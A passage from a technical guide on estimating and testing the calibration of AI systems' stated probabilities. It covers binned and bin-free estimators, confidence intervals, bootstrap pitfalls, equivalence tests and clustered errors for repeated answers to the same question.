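The pair estimator removes the error from noise, but not the error from putting different stated probabilities in one bin. If a system is underconfident by 0.1 at 0.82 and overconfident by 0.1 at 0.88, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 may show no error. With unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. Kumar and colleagues showed that for any set of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true root-mean-square calibration error is at least 0.49.

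The problem also occurs in practice, not only in that contrived case. Using 15 bins, Kumar and colleagues estimated the calibration error of a recalibrated image classifier at about 0.02 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With finer bins, the estimate was at least twice as large, a statistically significant increase.

Widening the bins reduces noise but hides real error. For a calibration function without abrupt changes, the analysis by Sun and colleagues implies that the number of bins for the debiased estimator should grow roughly as N^0.4. If the unknown constant in that rule is near 1, the rule gives about 8 bins for 200 rows and 40 for 10,000. Evaluators should fix the number before they see the outcomes. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues point out that a free choice of bins lets an analyst fudge the result, knowingly or not.

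The estimate also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Equal-width bins divide the probability scale evenly, while equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of rows. Most systems state high probabilities far more often than low ones, so the lower equal-width bins contain few rows and are the noisiest. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins had consistently lower bias.

Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule for the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins, adds one at a time, and stops just before the success rate in some bin falls below that of the bin to its left. The rule assumes that a real calibration function rises, so a fall is probably noise. For seven of ten image classifiers, using this rule led to the same choice of recalibration method as using their best estimate of the true error, compared with three for ordinary binned ECE. The rule gave the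 least biased estimates of any method they tried at realistic levels of miscalibration. For perfectly calibrated systems, it used too many bins, and the debiased estimator did better. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies the rule to language models.

Language models that write out their confidence use very few distinct values, which creates a different problem for binning. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most of GPT-5.2's stated confidences on a general-knowledge exam were 90, 95 or 100. A small shift in a bin boundary could move a large share of the answers into another bin, and going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. Equal-mass bins don't solve this, because a boundary may fall in the middle of a large group of identical values.

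A better choice for such a record is one bin for each distinct stated probability. The evaluator then has no boundaries to choose, and errors at neighbouring values cannot cancel each other. Values with few rows may need merging with a neighbour, and the evaluator can also set that rule in advance.

### Letting the data set the bins

The number of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different diagrams. Their alternative, CORP, uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated probability rises.

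The algorithm is simple enough to do by hand. It lists the distinct stated probabilities in order, with the observed frequency at each. Whenever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two groups and gives both their combined frequency. It repeats this until no falls remain. Suppose a system gives ten answers at each of five values:

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | After pooling |
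|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The pooled groups serve as the bins. CORP measures miscalibration by replacing each stated probability with its group's pooled frequency and taking the resulting drop in the Brier score. In this example the drop is 0.011. Murphy's reliability term, which uses a separate bin for each stated probability, would be 0.012. The two are equal whenever the observed frequencies already rise with the stated probability.

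CORP suits records in which higher stated probabilities go with more frequent success, and it is especially good for drawing reliability diagrams. In simulations, its curve was closer to the true calibration curve than binned curves were in nearly every setting. The exception was when the true curve was nearly flat, where using very few bins did slightly better. This matters for language models whose stated confidence barely differs between right and wrong answers.

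CORP still has the upward bias, because its measure is never negative and CORP fits the curve to the same outcomes it scores. A perfectly calibrated system will therefore tend to get a positive value in a finite record.

Splitting the data solves that problem. The evaluator fits a recalibration curve g on one part of the rows and uses the rest to see how much g improves the Brier score. The expected improvement is

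E[(π(p) − p)²] − E[(π(p) − g(p))²]

which is the true squared calibration error minus the error of the fitted curve. A poor fit can only lower the result, so on average this method does not overstate miscalibration. *V-ECE* (2026) develops estimators of this kind and shows that for absolute calibration error the fit has an even easier job. It needs only to get the direction of the error right at each stated probability. The evaluator can use one half of the data to decide where the system looks overconfident and where it looks underconfident. In the other half, the evaluator reverses the sign of the residuals where the system looked overconfident and then takes the mean. The cost is that fewer rows remain for each step, which hurts in a record of 200.

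### Smoothing and neighbouring rows

Kernel methods avoid bins by estimating π(p) as a weighted average of outcomes at nearby stated probabilities, with closer rows counting for more. They suit records with thousands of rows and continuous scores, such as token probabilities, where any bin boundary would be arbitrary. But choosing the width of the kernel involves the same compromise as choosing the width of a bin. Roelofs and colleagues tested one kernel estimator that had the least bias of any method for perfectly calibrated systems and by far the most for realistic ones. They think the rule for setting its width worked on the artificial data its inventors had used to test it but failed on other distributions.

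SmoothECE is a newer kernel measure whose width is set automatically. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports it alongside ECE with equal-width and equal-mass bins. If the three agree, the result probably doesn't depend on where the bin boundaries fell. Agreement is weaker evidence that the value is right, because all three are non-negative and use the same noisy outcomes.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, do without both bins and kernels. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the rows by stated probability, multiplies each residual by the next one, and adds up the products:

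rankECE = (1/N) · (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r_(N−1)r_N)

The rankECE estimator works for the same reason as the pair estimator. Neighbouring rows have almost the same stated probability but independent outcomes, so the expected product of their residuals is close to the squared error at that point. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most (1 + T)/N, where T is the total variation of π(p) − p (the sum of all its rises and falls). If π never decreases, T is at most 2, so with 200 rows the shortfall is at most 0.015.

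In tests on four sentiment classifiers, rankECE was much closer than binned estimates to the squared error in a large reference sample. But Chatterjee and Barber compared it with the plain binned estimator, not the debiased one, which is less noisy than rankECE when the sample is small. For a calibrated system with 200 rows and a residual variance of 0.16, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.011. The debiased pair estimator with ten bins of 20 has a standard deviation of about 0.004, because it averages 1,900 products and rankECE uses only 199. A true gap of 0.10 is only 0.01 on this squared scale, about the same size as rankECE's standard deviation. RankECE is better suited to a large record in which the calibration function may rise and fall many times. Its basic form assumes that no two rows share a stated probability, but Chatterjee and Barber extend it to ties.

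### What no estimator can do

All of these methods assume that the calibration function does not vary arbitrarily between the observed values. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *T-Cal* that some such assumption is necessary, because no method can reliably detect miscalibration from a finite record if the calibration function can be any continuous function.

Suppose a system states probabilities to so many decimal places that no value occurs twice, and consider only values very near 0.8. If the system is calibrated, each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the squared calibration error is 0. Suppose instead that answers are always right at a random 80% of these exact values and always wrong at the rest. The squared calibration error is then about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

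An evaluator who sees each value only once gets the same kind of data in both worlds. The values are all near 0.8, about 80% of the answers are right, and the errors show no pattern. Any estimator must therefore give the same result on average in both worlds. The best compromise is an estimate of 0.08, which is wrong by 0.08 in either world.

Chatterjee and Barber state the general version. If the system's probabilities fill some interval around a value c, then every estimator has a case where its expected value differs from the true squared error by at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.08 at c = 0.8. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rows, so more data doesn't lower it.

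In the second world, the calibration function jumps repeatedly between 0 and 1. Limiting how fast the function can change helps. Requiring only continuity would rule out the jumps, but the function could still swing up and down between any two observed values. Lee and colleagues assume a limit on the rate of change and test for miscalibration by computing debiased estimates with several bin widths.

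The result is less worrying for written probabilities than for token probabilities. A model that writes only multiples of 0.05 uses at most 21 values, and each common one recurs many times. The evaluator can then estimate the success rate at each value directly, without assuming how the rate varies between values.

### Upper bounds on the error

Evaluators often want to show that calibration error is small, and an upper bound is more useful for this than an estimate. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on absolute calibration error that hold for any sample size, provided the rows are independent.

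One upper bound on calibration error requires only a known limit on the total variation of the calibration function. If higher stated probabilities never go with lower success rates, that limit is 1, because the function can't rise by more than 1 in total. The evaluator splits the rows into two parts and fits a step function to the outcomes in the first part, with a penalty on the size of its jumps. The evaluator then measures the average distance between the stated probabilities and the fitted function on the second part. Adding allowances for sampling error and for error in the fit gives a total that, with a probability the evaluator chooses, such as 95%, is at least as large as the true calibration error.

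No finite record can confirm a limit on total variation, so Ciosek and colleagues also offer a method that works without such a limit. The method adds a small random amount to every score before the system outputs it. Each output could then come from a range of original scores, so its success rate is a weighted average over that range, which makes the new calibration function smooth. If h is the typical size of the change, the slope of the new function is at most 1/(2h). In tests on film reviews, spam and images, an h of 1/64 had almost no effect on AUROC. The resulting bound applies to the system with the random changes, so the developer has to deploy that version.

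Even with the smoothing, Ciosek and colleagues needed about ten million rows to bound the error to within 0.01 to 0.02. In theory, halving the gap between the bound and the true error takes eight times as many rows with smoothing, and sixteen times as many with only a limit on total variation. Ordinary binned ECE has no guarantee, but it was very competitive on three of their four artificial examples. On the fourth, its error stayed large no matter how many rows they added.

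### The signed mean residual

Many evaluations of AI systems have only a few hundred rows. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 percentage points with fewer than 500 rows, and they needed more than 10,000 rows to detect an error of 2 points. With a small record, we can tell much more reliably whether the system is overconfident or underconfident overall, by taking the mean residual and keeping its sign.

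The mean residual needs no bins and no assumption about the shape of the calibration function, and it is unbiased at any sample size. With 200 independent rows and a residual variance of 0.16, its standard error is √(0.16/200) = 0.028. For a calibrated system it will vary around zero, whereas binned ECE with ten bins will vary around 0.07. It also gives the direction of the error, which developers need if they want to correct it. For these reasons it should be the main result of any small evaluation, with the debiased squared error as a supplement. (The next question is how to put an interval around either of them.)

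The true mean residual is never larger in size than the absolute calibration error, because averaging with the signs left in can only make errors cancel. Strong evidence that the mean residual is −0.07 is therefore also evidence of a calibration error of at least 0.07. But a mean residual near zero doesn't show that a system is calibrated. Consider a system that states only two probabilities:

| Stated probability | Share of rows | True frequency | Expected residual |
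|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The expected mean residual is zero, yet the system is off by 0.1 on every answer. A product that acts only on answers marked 0.9 would make twice as many mistakes as the system's confidence implies. The simplest safeguard is to report the mean residual separately for two or three broad ranges of stated probability, chosen in advance. If a product has a threshold for acting on an answer, that is the natural place to divide the ranges.

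Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues offer a way to look for cancelling errors without choosing ranges. The evaluator sorts the rows by stated probability, with ties in random order, and keeps a running total of the residuals divided by N. The last value of this total is the mean residual. The distance between its highest and lowest points, including the starting value of zero, equals the largest absolute total over any set of consecutive rows. In the example, the running total rises to about +0.05 over the 0.6 rows and falls back to about zero over the 0.9 rows, so the distance is about 0.05.

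This measure is also biased upward, but the evaluator can calculate the bias. For a large calibrated record, the expected distance is about 1.6 times the standard error of the mean residual. In this example, the expected distance is about 0.046 with 200 rows, so a distance of 0.05 would be little evidence of miscalibration. With 2,000 rows it is about 0.015, and the cancelling errors would be easy to see.

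## Putting an interval around the estimate

If the rows are independent, a 95% interval for the mean residual extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, because the mean residual can take either sign and its sampling error is close to normal. The 400 rows in the invented bin have a residual variance of about 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.17, so the standard error is √(0.17/400) = 0.021. The interval around −0.07 is therefore −0.11 to −0.03, which suggests overconfidence. But this calculation treats ten answers to one question as ten independent trials, which they probably are not.

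An interval around calibration error is harder to construct, even when the rows are independent. The error can't be negative, a perfectly calibrated system has an error of exactly zero, and estimates are distributed differently when the true error is zero than when it is positive.

### Estimating a squared mean

Sun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simpler problem. Suppose we take the mean X of n independent measurements, each with true mean θ and variance 1, and want to estimate θ². Write e for the error X − θ, which has a typical size of 1/√n. Then

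X² − θ² = 2θe + e²

If θ is not zero, the first term dominates in a large sample and the error shrinks like 1/√n. If θ is zero, only e² remains, and it shrinks like 1/n. The standard deviation of X² shows the difference:

| Measurements | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.010 |

A hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 100 at zero, but only by a factor of 10 at 0.5.

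This causes problems for the usual interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error. For X² the large-sample standard error is 2|X|/√n, which is close to zero whenever X is. If θ is zero, a 90% interval of this kind around the debiased estimate X² − 1/n lies entirely below zero about 22% of the time, even though a squared mean cannot be negative.

Small values of θ also cause problems. Wu and Neale (2012), in *Adjusted Confidence Intervals for a Bounded Parameter*, found the same problem with variances in twin studies. They point out that the sample size required for an ordinary test grows without limit as the true value approaches the boundary.

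### Building the interval

Sun and colleagues compute the debiased pair estimate of squared calibration error in equal-width bins. They use one standard error for a calibrated system and another for a miscalibrated system.

If the system is calibrated, a bin with stated probabilities near pₖ adds about 2[pₖ(1 − pₖ)]²/N² to the variance of T, almost regardless of how many rows it holds. The standard error is therefore

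SE₀ ≈ √(2 · Σ [pₖ(1 − pₖ)]²) / N

The outcomes play no part in this formula. Sun and colleagues write the sum as an integral over the whole range of probabilities.

If the system is miscalibrated, let mₖ be the mean residual in bin k, sₖ² the residual variance and wₖ the bin's share of the rows. Then

SE₁ = √( [Σ wₖmₖ⁴ − (Σ wₖmₖ²)² + 4 · Σ wₖmₖ²sₖ²] / N )

The first two terms measure how much the squared error varies between bins, which matters because another sample would contain a different mix of stated probabilities. The last term comes from chance in the outcomes.

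The next step is to replace T by zero if it is negative. For a 90% interval, the upper limit is T + 1.645 · SE₁. The lower limit is the middle one of three numbers: T − 1.645 · SE₁, T/2 and T − 1.282 · SE₁, with zero in place of a negative result. With T = 0.0100, which corresponds to a calibration error of 0.10, the rule gives:

| SE₁ | T − 1.645 · SE₁ | T/2 | T − 1.282 · SE₁ | Lower limit | Interval after taking roots |
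|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0067 | 0.0050 | 0.0074 | 0.0067 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 0.0035 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| 0.0060 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.05 to 0.14 |

This rule comes from Wu and Neale. A 90% interval contains every true value t that a test at the 10% level would not reject. The p-value of that test is the chance of an estimate at least as far from t as the observed one. If the observed estimate is more than twice t, an equally large miss in the other direction would fall below zero, which is impossible because negative estimates are set to zero. Only upward misses then count, which halves the p-value, so the smaller multiplier of 1.282 applies. The multiplier changes where t is half the estimate, which is why T/2 appears in the rule.

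Zero needs separate treatment because SE₁ is the wrong standard error for a calibrated system. The interval includes zero only if T is below 1.282 · SE₀. Some intervals therefore contain every small positive value but not zero. Finally, taking square roots puts the interval back on the probability scale.

The theory behind the interval is for large samples. It assumes that the calibration function has no abrupt changes and that the system's probabilities cover the whole range. If the system states one probability per answer and the calibration function has a limited slope, the number of bins must also grow faster than N^0.25 and more slowly than N. Using N^0.4 bins satisfies this.

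A language model that only ever writes 0.9, 0.95 or 1 violates the assumption about coverage. The integral for SE₀ would include empty bins, and the interval would include zero too often. We can instead sum over the occupied bins, or find the cut-off by simulation, drawing new outcomes from the stated probabilities. Sun and colleagues compared their cut-off with the test of Lee and colleagues, whose cut-off they set using 1,000 simulations. The two detected miscalibration about equally often.

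### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a more familiar way to get an interval. It redraws the rows with replacement many times and recomputes the estimate each time. The most common form reports the middle 90% of the results. The bootstrap needs no formulas, and researchers often use it for calibration error.

Sun and colleagues tested it in three simulated settings with 100 rows per dataset. The stated probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first setting and were mostly near 1 in the second. The third setting had ten possible answers, and they tested the two highest probabilities together. In each setting they varied the true calibration error from zero upwards, generated 1,000 datasets at every level and counted how often a 90% interval contained the true value.

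Sun and colleagues' interval had valid coverage even with so few rows. The bootstrap's coverage fell well below the 90% target when the calibration error was small. Its intervals were much wider than Sun and colleagues', especially near zero, so the coverage was low because the intervals were in the wrong place, not because they were too narrow. Two other general-purpose methods, subsampling and the adaptive HulC (which splits the data into parts), reached or exceeded the target, but their intervals were also wider than Sun and colleagues'.

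Duplicate rows are a likely reason. The debiased estimator leaves out the product of a residual with itself, but a redrawn sample repeats many rows, so some of its products pair a residual with its own copy. Those products are never negative, so they bring back the upward bias. For ten bins with equal residual variance, the recomputed estimates are on average about √(10/2) = 2.2 times SE₀ higher than the original. For a calibrated system, that is enough to put many intervals entirely above zero.

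The choice of interval method can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues examined a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic information. Its estimated calibration error was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which would mean the model is miscalibrated. Their own interval ran from 0 to 8.27%, so it does not rule out perfect calibration. On the squared scale used for the calculation, the midpoint of the bootstrap interval is more than three times the estimate. An upward shift from duplicate rows in the bootstrap samples would produce that pattern.

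These objections don't apply to bootstrapping the mean residual, which has no boundary at zero and involves no products of rows. Redrawing whole clusters, a standard way to handle dependent rows, therefore still works for it.

### Consistency bars

A reliability diagram should show how far its points could stray from the diagonal by chance. *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) does this with consistency bars, which mark where the observed frequencies would probably fall if the system were calibrated. In the simplest version, the evaluator keeps the stated probabilities fixed, simulates each outcome with its stated probability, and records the frequency in every bin. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the frequencies in a bin form its bar.

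If every row in a bin has the same stated probability, the binomial distribution gives the bar directly. For 20 rows stated at 0.8, the bar runs from 12 to 19 right answers, or 60% to 95%. A calibrated system lands in that range about 98% of the time, rather than 95%, because the count can only take whole values. An observed frequency of 65% is unremarkable with 20 rows, though it may look bad on the diagram. With 100 rows, the bar runs only from 72% to 88%.

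Each bar covers only one bin. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) notes that ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The simplest remedy is to test each bin at 0.5%, which widens the bars. This correction is only slightly stricter than necessary when the bins share no rows.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) provides both consistency bands and confidence bands for CORP diagrams. The two look similar but mean different things. Consistency bands lie around the diagonal and assume calibration. Confidence bands lie around the estimated curve and, over many repetitions, contain the true frequency at the chosen rate. Both assume that the rows are independent, or at least exchangeable.

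Suppose the system gets 14 of the 20 answers right. The observed 70% is inside the consistency bar, so the result is compatible with calibration. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency, 46% to 88%, contains 80%. Unlike the consistency bar, it also shows that the data are compatible with a system that is right less than half the time.

We can also put one confidence band around the whole calibration function. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) do this in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, assuming only that the function never falls as the stated probability rises. They sort the rows by stated probability and compute exact binomial limits for every run of consecutive rows, corrected for the number of runs. Because the function never falls, the upper limit for a run also holds for all stated probabilities below it, and the lower limit for all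 those above. At each point, they use the tightest limits that apply. The band is valid at any sample size, but it needs at least 5,000 rows to be usefully narrow.

### Showing that the error is small

A point inside its consistency bar doesn't show that the system is calibrated. With the earlier bar from 60% to 95%, a system whose true success rate is 70% when it states 80% would still produce a point inside the bar 89% of the time. If the true rate were only 60%, the system would make twice as many errors as it should, but the point would still land inside the bar 60% of the time.

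More rows make a test more sensitive, but slowly. If the calibration function has a limited slope, the result of Lee and colleagues implies that the smallest error any test can reliably detect shrinks no faster than N^(−0.4), where N is the number of rows. Halving that error takes between five and six times as many rows. Chatterjee and Barber give a test based on rankECE whose false-alarm rate is guaranteed at any sample size, but it is insensitive when there are few rows. At the 5% level, with 200 rows and a residual variance of 0.16, it rejects calibration only if rankECE exceeds 0.056. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 at every stated probability, so passing this test with 200 rows is very weak evidence of calibration.

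With large records, by contrast, a test can reject a system over differences too small to matter in practice. Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, warn that this becomes more likely as the sample grows. If a system states 0.80 and is right 79% of the time, the expected gap is 2.5 standard errors with 10,000 rows and 7.9 with 100,000. A test of exact calibration would almost certainly reject the system with the larger record, even though hardly anyone would care about a gap of one percentage point.

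It is usually more useful to test whether the error is smaller than some tolerance. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the error is at least as large as the tolerance, so a small record counts against the system instead of in its favour. For the mean residual, the evaluator computes a 90% interval and passes the system only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the tolerance. A system whose true mean residual is outside those limits then passes at most about 5% of the time.

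With 200 rows, a residual variance of 0.16 and an observed mean residual of −0.01, the 90% interval runs from −0.057 to +0.037. The system fails at a tolerance of 0.05, even though the estimate is close to zero. With 2,000 rows the interval would run from −0.025 to +0.005, and it would pass. An evaluator can work out in advance how many independent rows give a system with a true mean residual of zero an 80% chance of passing:

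| Tolerance | Rows needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 140 |
| 0.05 | 550 |
| 0.02 | 3,400 |
| 0.01 | 13,700 |

Some tests allow a tolerance but still presume that the system is calibrated unless the data show otherwise. Valentin suggests tolerances of 0.01 to 0.05 and rejects a system only if its results fall outside the tolerance by more than chance would explain. This prevents a large record from failing a system over a trivial deviation, and a one-sided version rejects overconfidence but not caution, which suits many safety applications. But passing still means only that the evaluator failed to find a problem. With 20 rows stated at 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.05, Valentin's two-sided rule passes any success rate from 55% to 100%. An equivalence test with the same tolerance could not pass any system on 20 rows, because the 90% interval is about 0.29 wide and the permitted range is only 0.10 wide.

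*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) studies tests with two thresholds for calibration error. A test should accept a system whose error is below the lower threshold and reject one whose error is above the higher threshold. Either verdict is acceptable in between. The paper's method requires the higher threshold to be more than four times the lower one.

The mean residual can be small even when calibration errors are large, because the errors can cancel. A claim about overall calibration error therefore needs an upper limit on that error. The interval from Sun and colleagues provides one for large samples, and the bounds from Ciosek and colleagues provide one without relying on large-sample theory. A confidence band for the calibration function can also be used. If the entire band lies within the tolerance of the diagonal, so does the calibration function, at the band's confidence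 level.

Three of the intervals Sun and colleagues report show why the upper limit matters more than whether the interval contains zero. Two are for the image classifiers DenseNet40 and ResNet110 after temperature scaling, a simple form of recalibration.

| System | Estimated error | Interval | Includes zero? | Upper limit below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's model | 4.52% | 0 to 8.27% | Yes | No |
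| DenseNet40 | 1.05% | 0 to 2.34% | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet110 | 1.83% | just above 0 to 2.86% | No | Yes |

A test of exact calibration would reject only ResNet110. With a tolerance of five percentage points, ResNet110 is acceptable, but the Alzheimer's model may not be. Sun and colleagues write that their interval for the Alzheimer's model suggests it is not miscalibrated. That claim is too strong, because the interval includes an error of 8%.

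The invented bin's 90% interval runs from about −0.10 to −0.04, so exact calibration is implausible if the rows are independent. With a tolerance of 0.05, however, the evaluator can't conclude whether the true mean residual is within the limits. A tolerance of 0.03 would put the whole interval outside the limits, and 0.11 would put it inside, so an evaluator who chose the tolerance after seeing the interval could reach either conclusion. The evaluator should therefore fix the tolerance beforehand, based on how large an error the people using the probabilities could accept.

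## Repeated answers to the same question

Ten answers to one question provide less information than one answer to each of ten questions, because a system that has a fact wrong will probably miss the question every time. The interval of −0.11 to −0.03 around the mean residual in the invented bin doesn't account for this, because it was calculated as if the 400 rows were independent.

Suppose the 40 questions in the bin divide as follows, and assume for simplicity that the system stated exactly 0.85 every time:

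| Right answers out of ten | Questions | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 210 |
| 9 | 7 | 63 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |

The system got 21 of the 40 questions right all ten times and missed four all ten times. If every answer had an independent 78% chance of being right, only about three questions would get ten right answers, and about one question in four million would get none. The result therefore depends heavily on which questions the evaluator happened to write. If the evaluator had replaced two of the questions the system always missed with two it always got right, 332 answers would have been right and the mean residual would have been −0.02.

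### Within-cluster correlation and the design effect

All the answers to one question form a cluster. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the residuals of two answers in the same cluster. If a single residual has variance v, two residuals from the same cluster have covariance ρv. In the table above, the average product of two such residuals, each measured from the overall mean, is 0.103. Since v is 0.17, ρ is 0.6.

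This correlation arises even if the system generates each answer afresh. Each question has its own success rate, and the ten answers are independent draws at that rate. But the evaluator doesn't know the rate, so a right answer suggests that the question is easy for the system and that the next answer is more likely to be right too.

To find the variance of the average of K residuals from one question, we add K variances and K(K − 1) covariances and divide by K²:

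variance of the average = [K·v + K(K − 1)·ρv] / K² = (v/K) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If the rows were independent, the variance of their mean would be v/K. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The design effect ranges from 1 when ρ is 0, where repeated answers are as informative as answers to new questions, to K when ρ is 1, where the repeats add no information.

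For the invented bin, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4:

| | Rows treated as independent | Allowing for ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 400 | 62 |
| Standard error | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| Gap of −0.07 in standard errors | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 95% interval | −0.11 to −0.03 | −0.17 to +0.03 |

A calibrated system would show a gap of 3.4 standard errors or more in about one in 1,400 evaluations, but a gap of 1.3 or more in almost one in five. The best estimate is still −0.07, but the evidence of overconfidence is now weak. The 90% interval, −0.16 to +0.02, is too wide for a verdict at any of the tolerances considered earlier, from 0.03 to 0.11.

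If the claim concerns only these 40 questions, the differences between questions no longer count as error. The standard error is √(0.17 × 0.4/400) = 0.013, so the gap is more than five standard errors. The system is almost certainly overconfident on these questions, but it may not be on others like them. (This treats the questions themselves as independent, although some share documents, which the next section takes up.)

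### Clustered standard errors

The formula for the design effect assumes that every question has the same number of answers, and it requires an estimate of ρ. A clustered standard error needs neither. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this method from the social sciences to benchmark scores, and it works the same way for residuals. With r for a row's residual and r̄ for the mean of all N residuals:

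clustered standard error = (1/N) · √( Σ over questions of [Σ over the question's rows of (r − r̄)]² )

The formula adds up each question's deviations before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction build up and opposite ones cancel. An ordinary standard error squares each row's deviation separately, so it doesn't account for correlation between answers to the same question.

In the invented bin, a question gets 7.8 right answers on average. A question with ten right answers is 2.2 above that average, and one with none is 7.8 below it. The squares of these differences add up to 440 across the 40 questions, and √440/400 = 0.052, the same result as before. The four questions with no right answers contribute 243 of the 440, so the evaluator should check their answer keys first.

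A simpler method gives almost the same standard error, 0.053. The evaluator averages the ten residuals for each question and computes an ordinary standard error from the 40 averages. Unlike averaging the stated probabilities, averaging residuals still measures the calibration of single replies.

Miller warns that a standard error pooled over all the answers is inconsistent, meaning it stays wrong however many questions the evaluator adds. The size of the error varies, but on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the clustered standard error was 1.62 percentage points and the ordinary one was 0.86. Their ratio implies a correlation ρ of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

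In most real records, the system states different probabilities for the same question, so its answers fall into several bins. The same formula works within each bin, applied to the rows of each question that fall in that bin. But the bins share questions, so their errors are correlated. One unusually hard question can pull several points of a reliability diagram below the diagonal, and the evaluator shouldn't count those points as separate evidence.

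### How large the correlation is in practice

The best measurements of the correlation between repeated answers come from models that grade answers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether a response to a reasoning question was correct. They measured the correlation, ρ, separately among correct and incorrect responses so that the difference between those groups would not inflate it. On the balanced half of their benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. On harder items, ρ fell as low as about 0.32. It had no apparent relation to model size.

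*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found similar values in a smaller study, in which two models scored responses to 29 questions 50 times each. The correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. A ρ of 0.6 is therefore realistic, but the range is too wide for an evaluator to use a value from another study.

These studies measured judgments, but calibration depends on residuals, whose correlation can differ from that of judgments if the system states lower probabilities for harder questions. If every stated probability equalled the question's own success rate, each question's expected residual would be zero, and so would ρ, however much the questions varied in difficulty. Within a narrow bin, however, the stated probabilities hardly vary, so the residuals are about as correlated as correctness is. Models also seem to have only a limited ability to predict which items they will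 get wrong. When Zhang and Martinez asked the judges to rate each item's difficulty, the ratings accounted for at most 35% of the excess variance, and for less than 15% in four of six models.

Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to make the answers more consistent. This mostly moves the variance from within questions to between them. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Miller calculates that the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4 and ρ rises to 1.

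Experimental results match this calculation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models on a coding benchmark and found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2, most of the noise came from differences between questions, and at 0.8 from differences between answers to the same question. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) studied models that search the web before answering. A temperature of zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison hardly changed (2.38 points against 2.36). Lowering the temperature also changes the system being tested, so its calibration may differ from the product's.

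### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap handles repeated answers by redrawing questions instead of rows. For the invented bin, the evaluator would:

1. Draw 40 questions at random, with replacement, from the 40 in the bin.
2. Keep all ten rows of each question drawn. If a question comes up twice, include its rows twice, as two separate clusters.
3. Compute the mean residual of the resulting 400 rows.
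4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The interval would run from about −0.18 to +0.03. It extends slightly lower than the standard-error interval because the questions with no right answers skew the distribution. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives every redrawn item a new cluster label, because software that groups rows by label would otherwise merge two copies of an item into one large cluster.

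Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean. It is more useful for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula, such as AUROC or the difference in calibration error between two methods. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate AI agents' confidence, resamples whole tasks and scores the new method and the one it is compared with on the same resampled set. The new method had the lower calibration error in all 18 comparisons, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in 16. Chandrahas (2026) provides the cluster bootstrap in *evalci*, a free Python library.

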